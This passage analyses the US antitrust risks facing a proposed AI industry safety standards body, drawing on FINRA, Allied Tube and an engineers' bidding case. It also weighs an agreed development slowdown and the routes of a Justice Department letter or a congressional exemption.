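Competitors who agree on common rules risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. FINRA has some protection because the SEC supervises it. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to certain restrictions on selling mutual funds, partly because the SEC had the power to oversee them. The Authority could not rely on this argument because it would have no supervisor.

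Courts usually tolerate private safety standards, which can help buyers and improve products, but their rulings depend heavily on who sets the standards and how they decide. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic conduit narrowly lost. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, immunity from antitrust law, even though the recruits had followed the association's rules. A vote by closed-model companies to adopt a test that open models could not pass might raise similar antitrust questions.

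Under a 2004 law, if a standards body notifies the government and uses open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, people who successfully sue it can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the body.

An agreement to slow down would carry more antitrust risk than a testing standard. Hassabis suggested that the standards body could coordinate "a slowdown in development" if the danger became serious enough. Rivals would then be agreeing to hold back new products, and a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, because engineers who lowered their prices might also do less careful work. The Court ruled that the association could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition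 itself was dangerous.

The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but the letter would not stop a competitor like Cohere from suing. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is a vice-chair of the White House task force, but his attendance at a meeting would not exempt anyone from the law. Congress could grant an exemption or let a public agency order the slowdown. Either would bring back the government role that the three companies had wanted in July but, by September, planned to do without.
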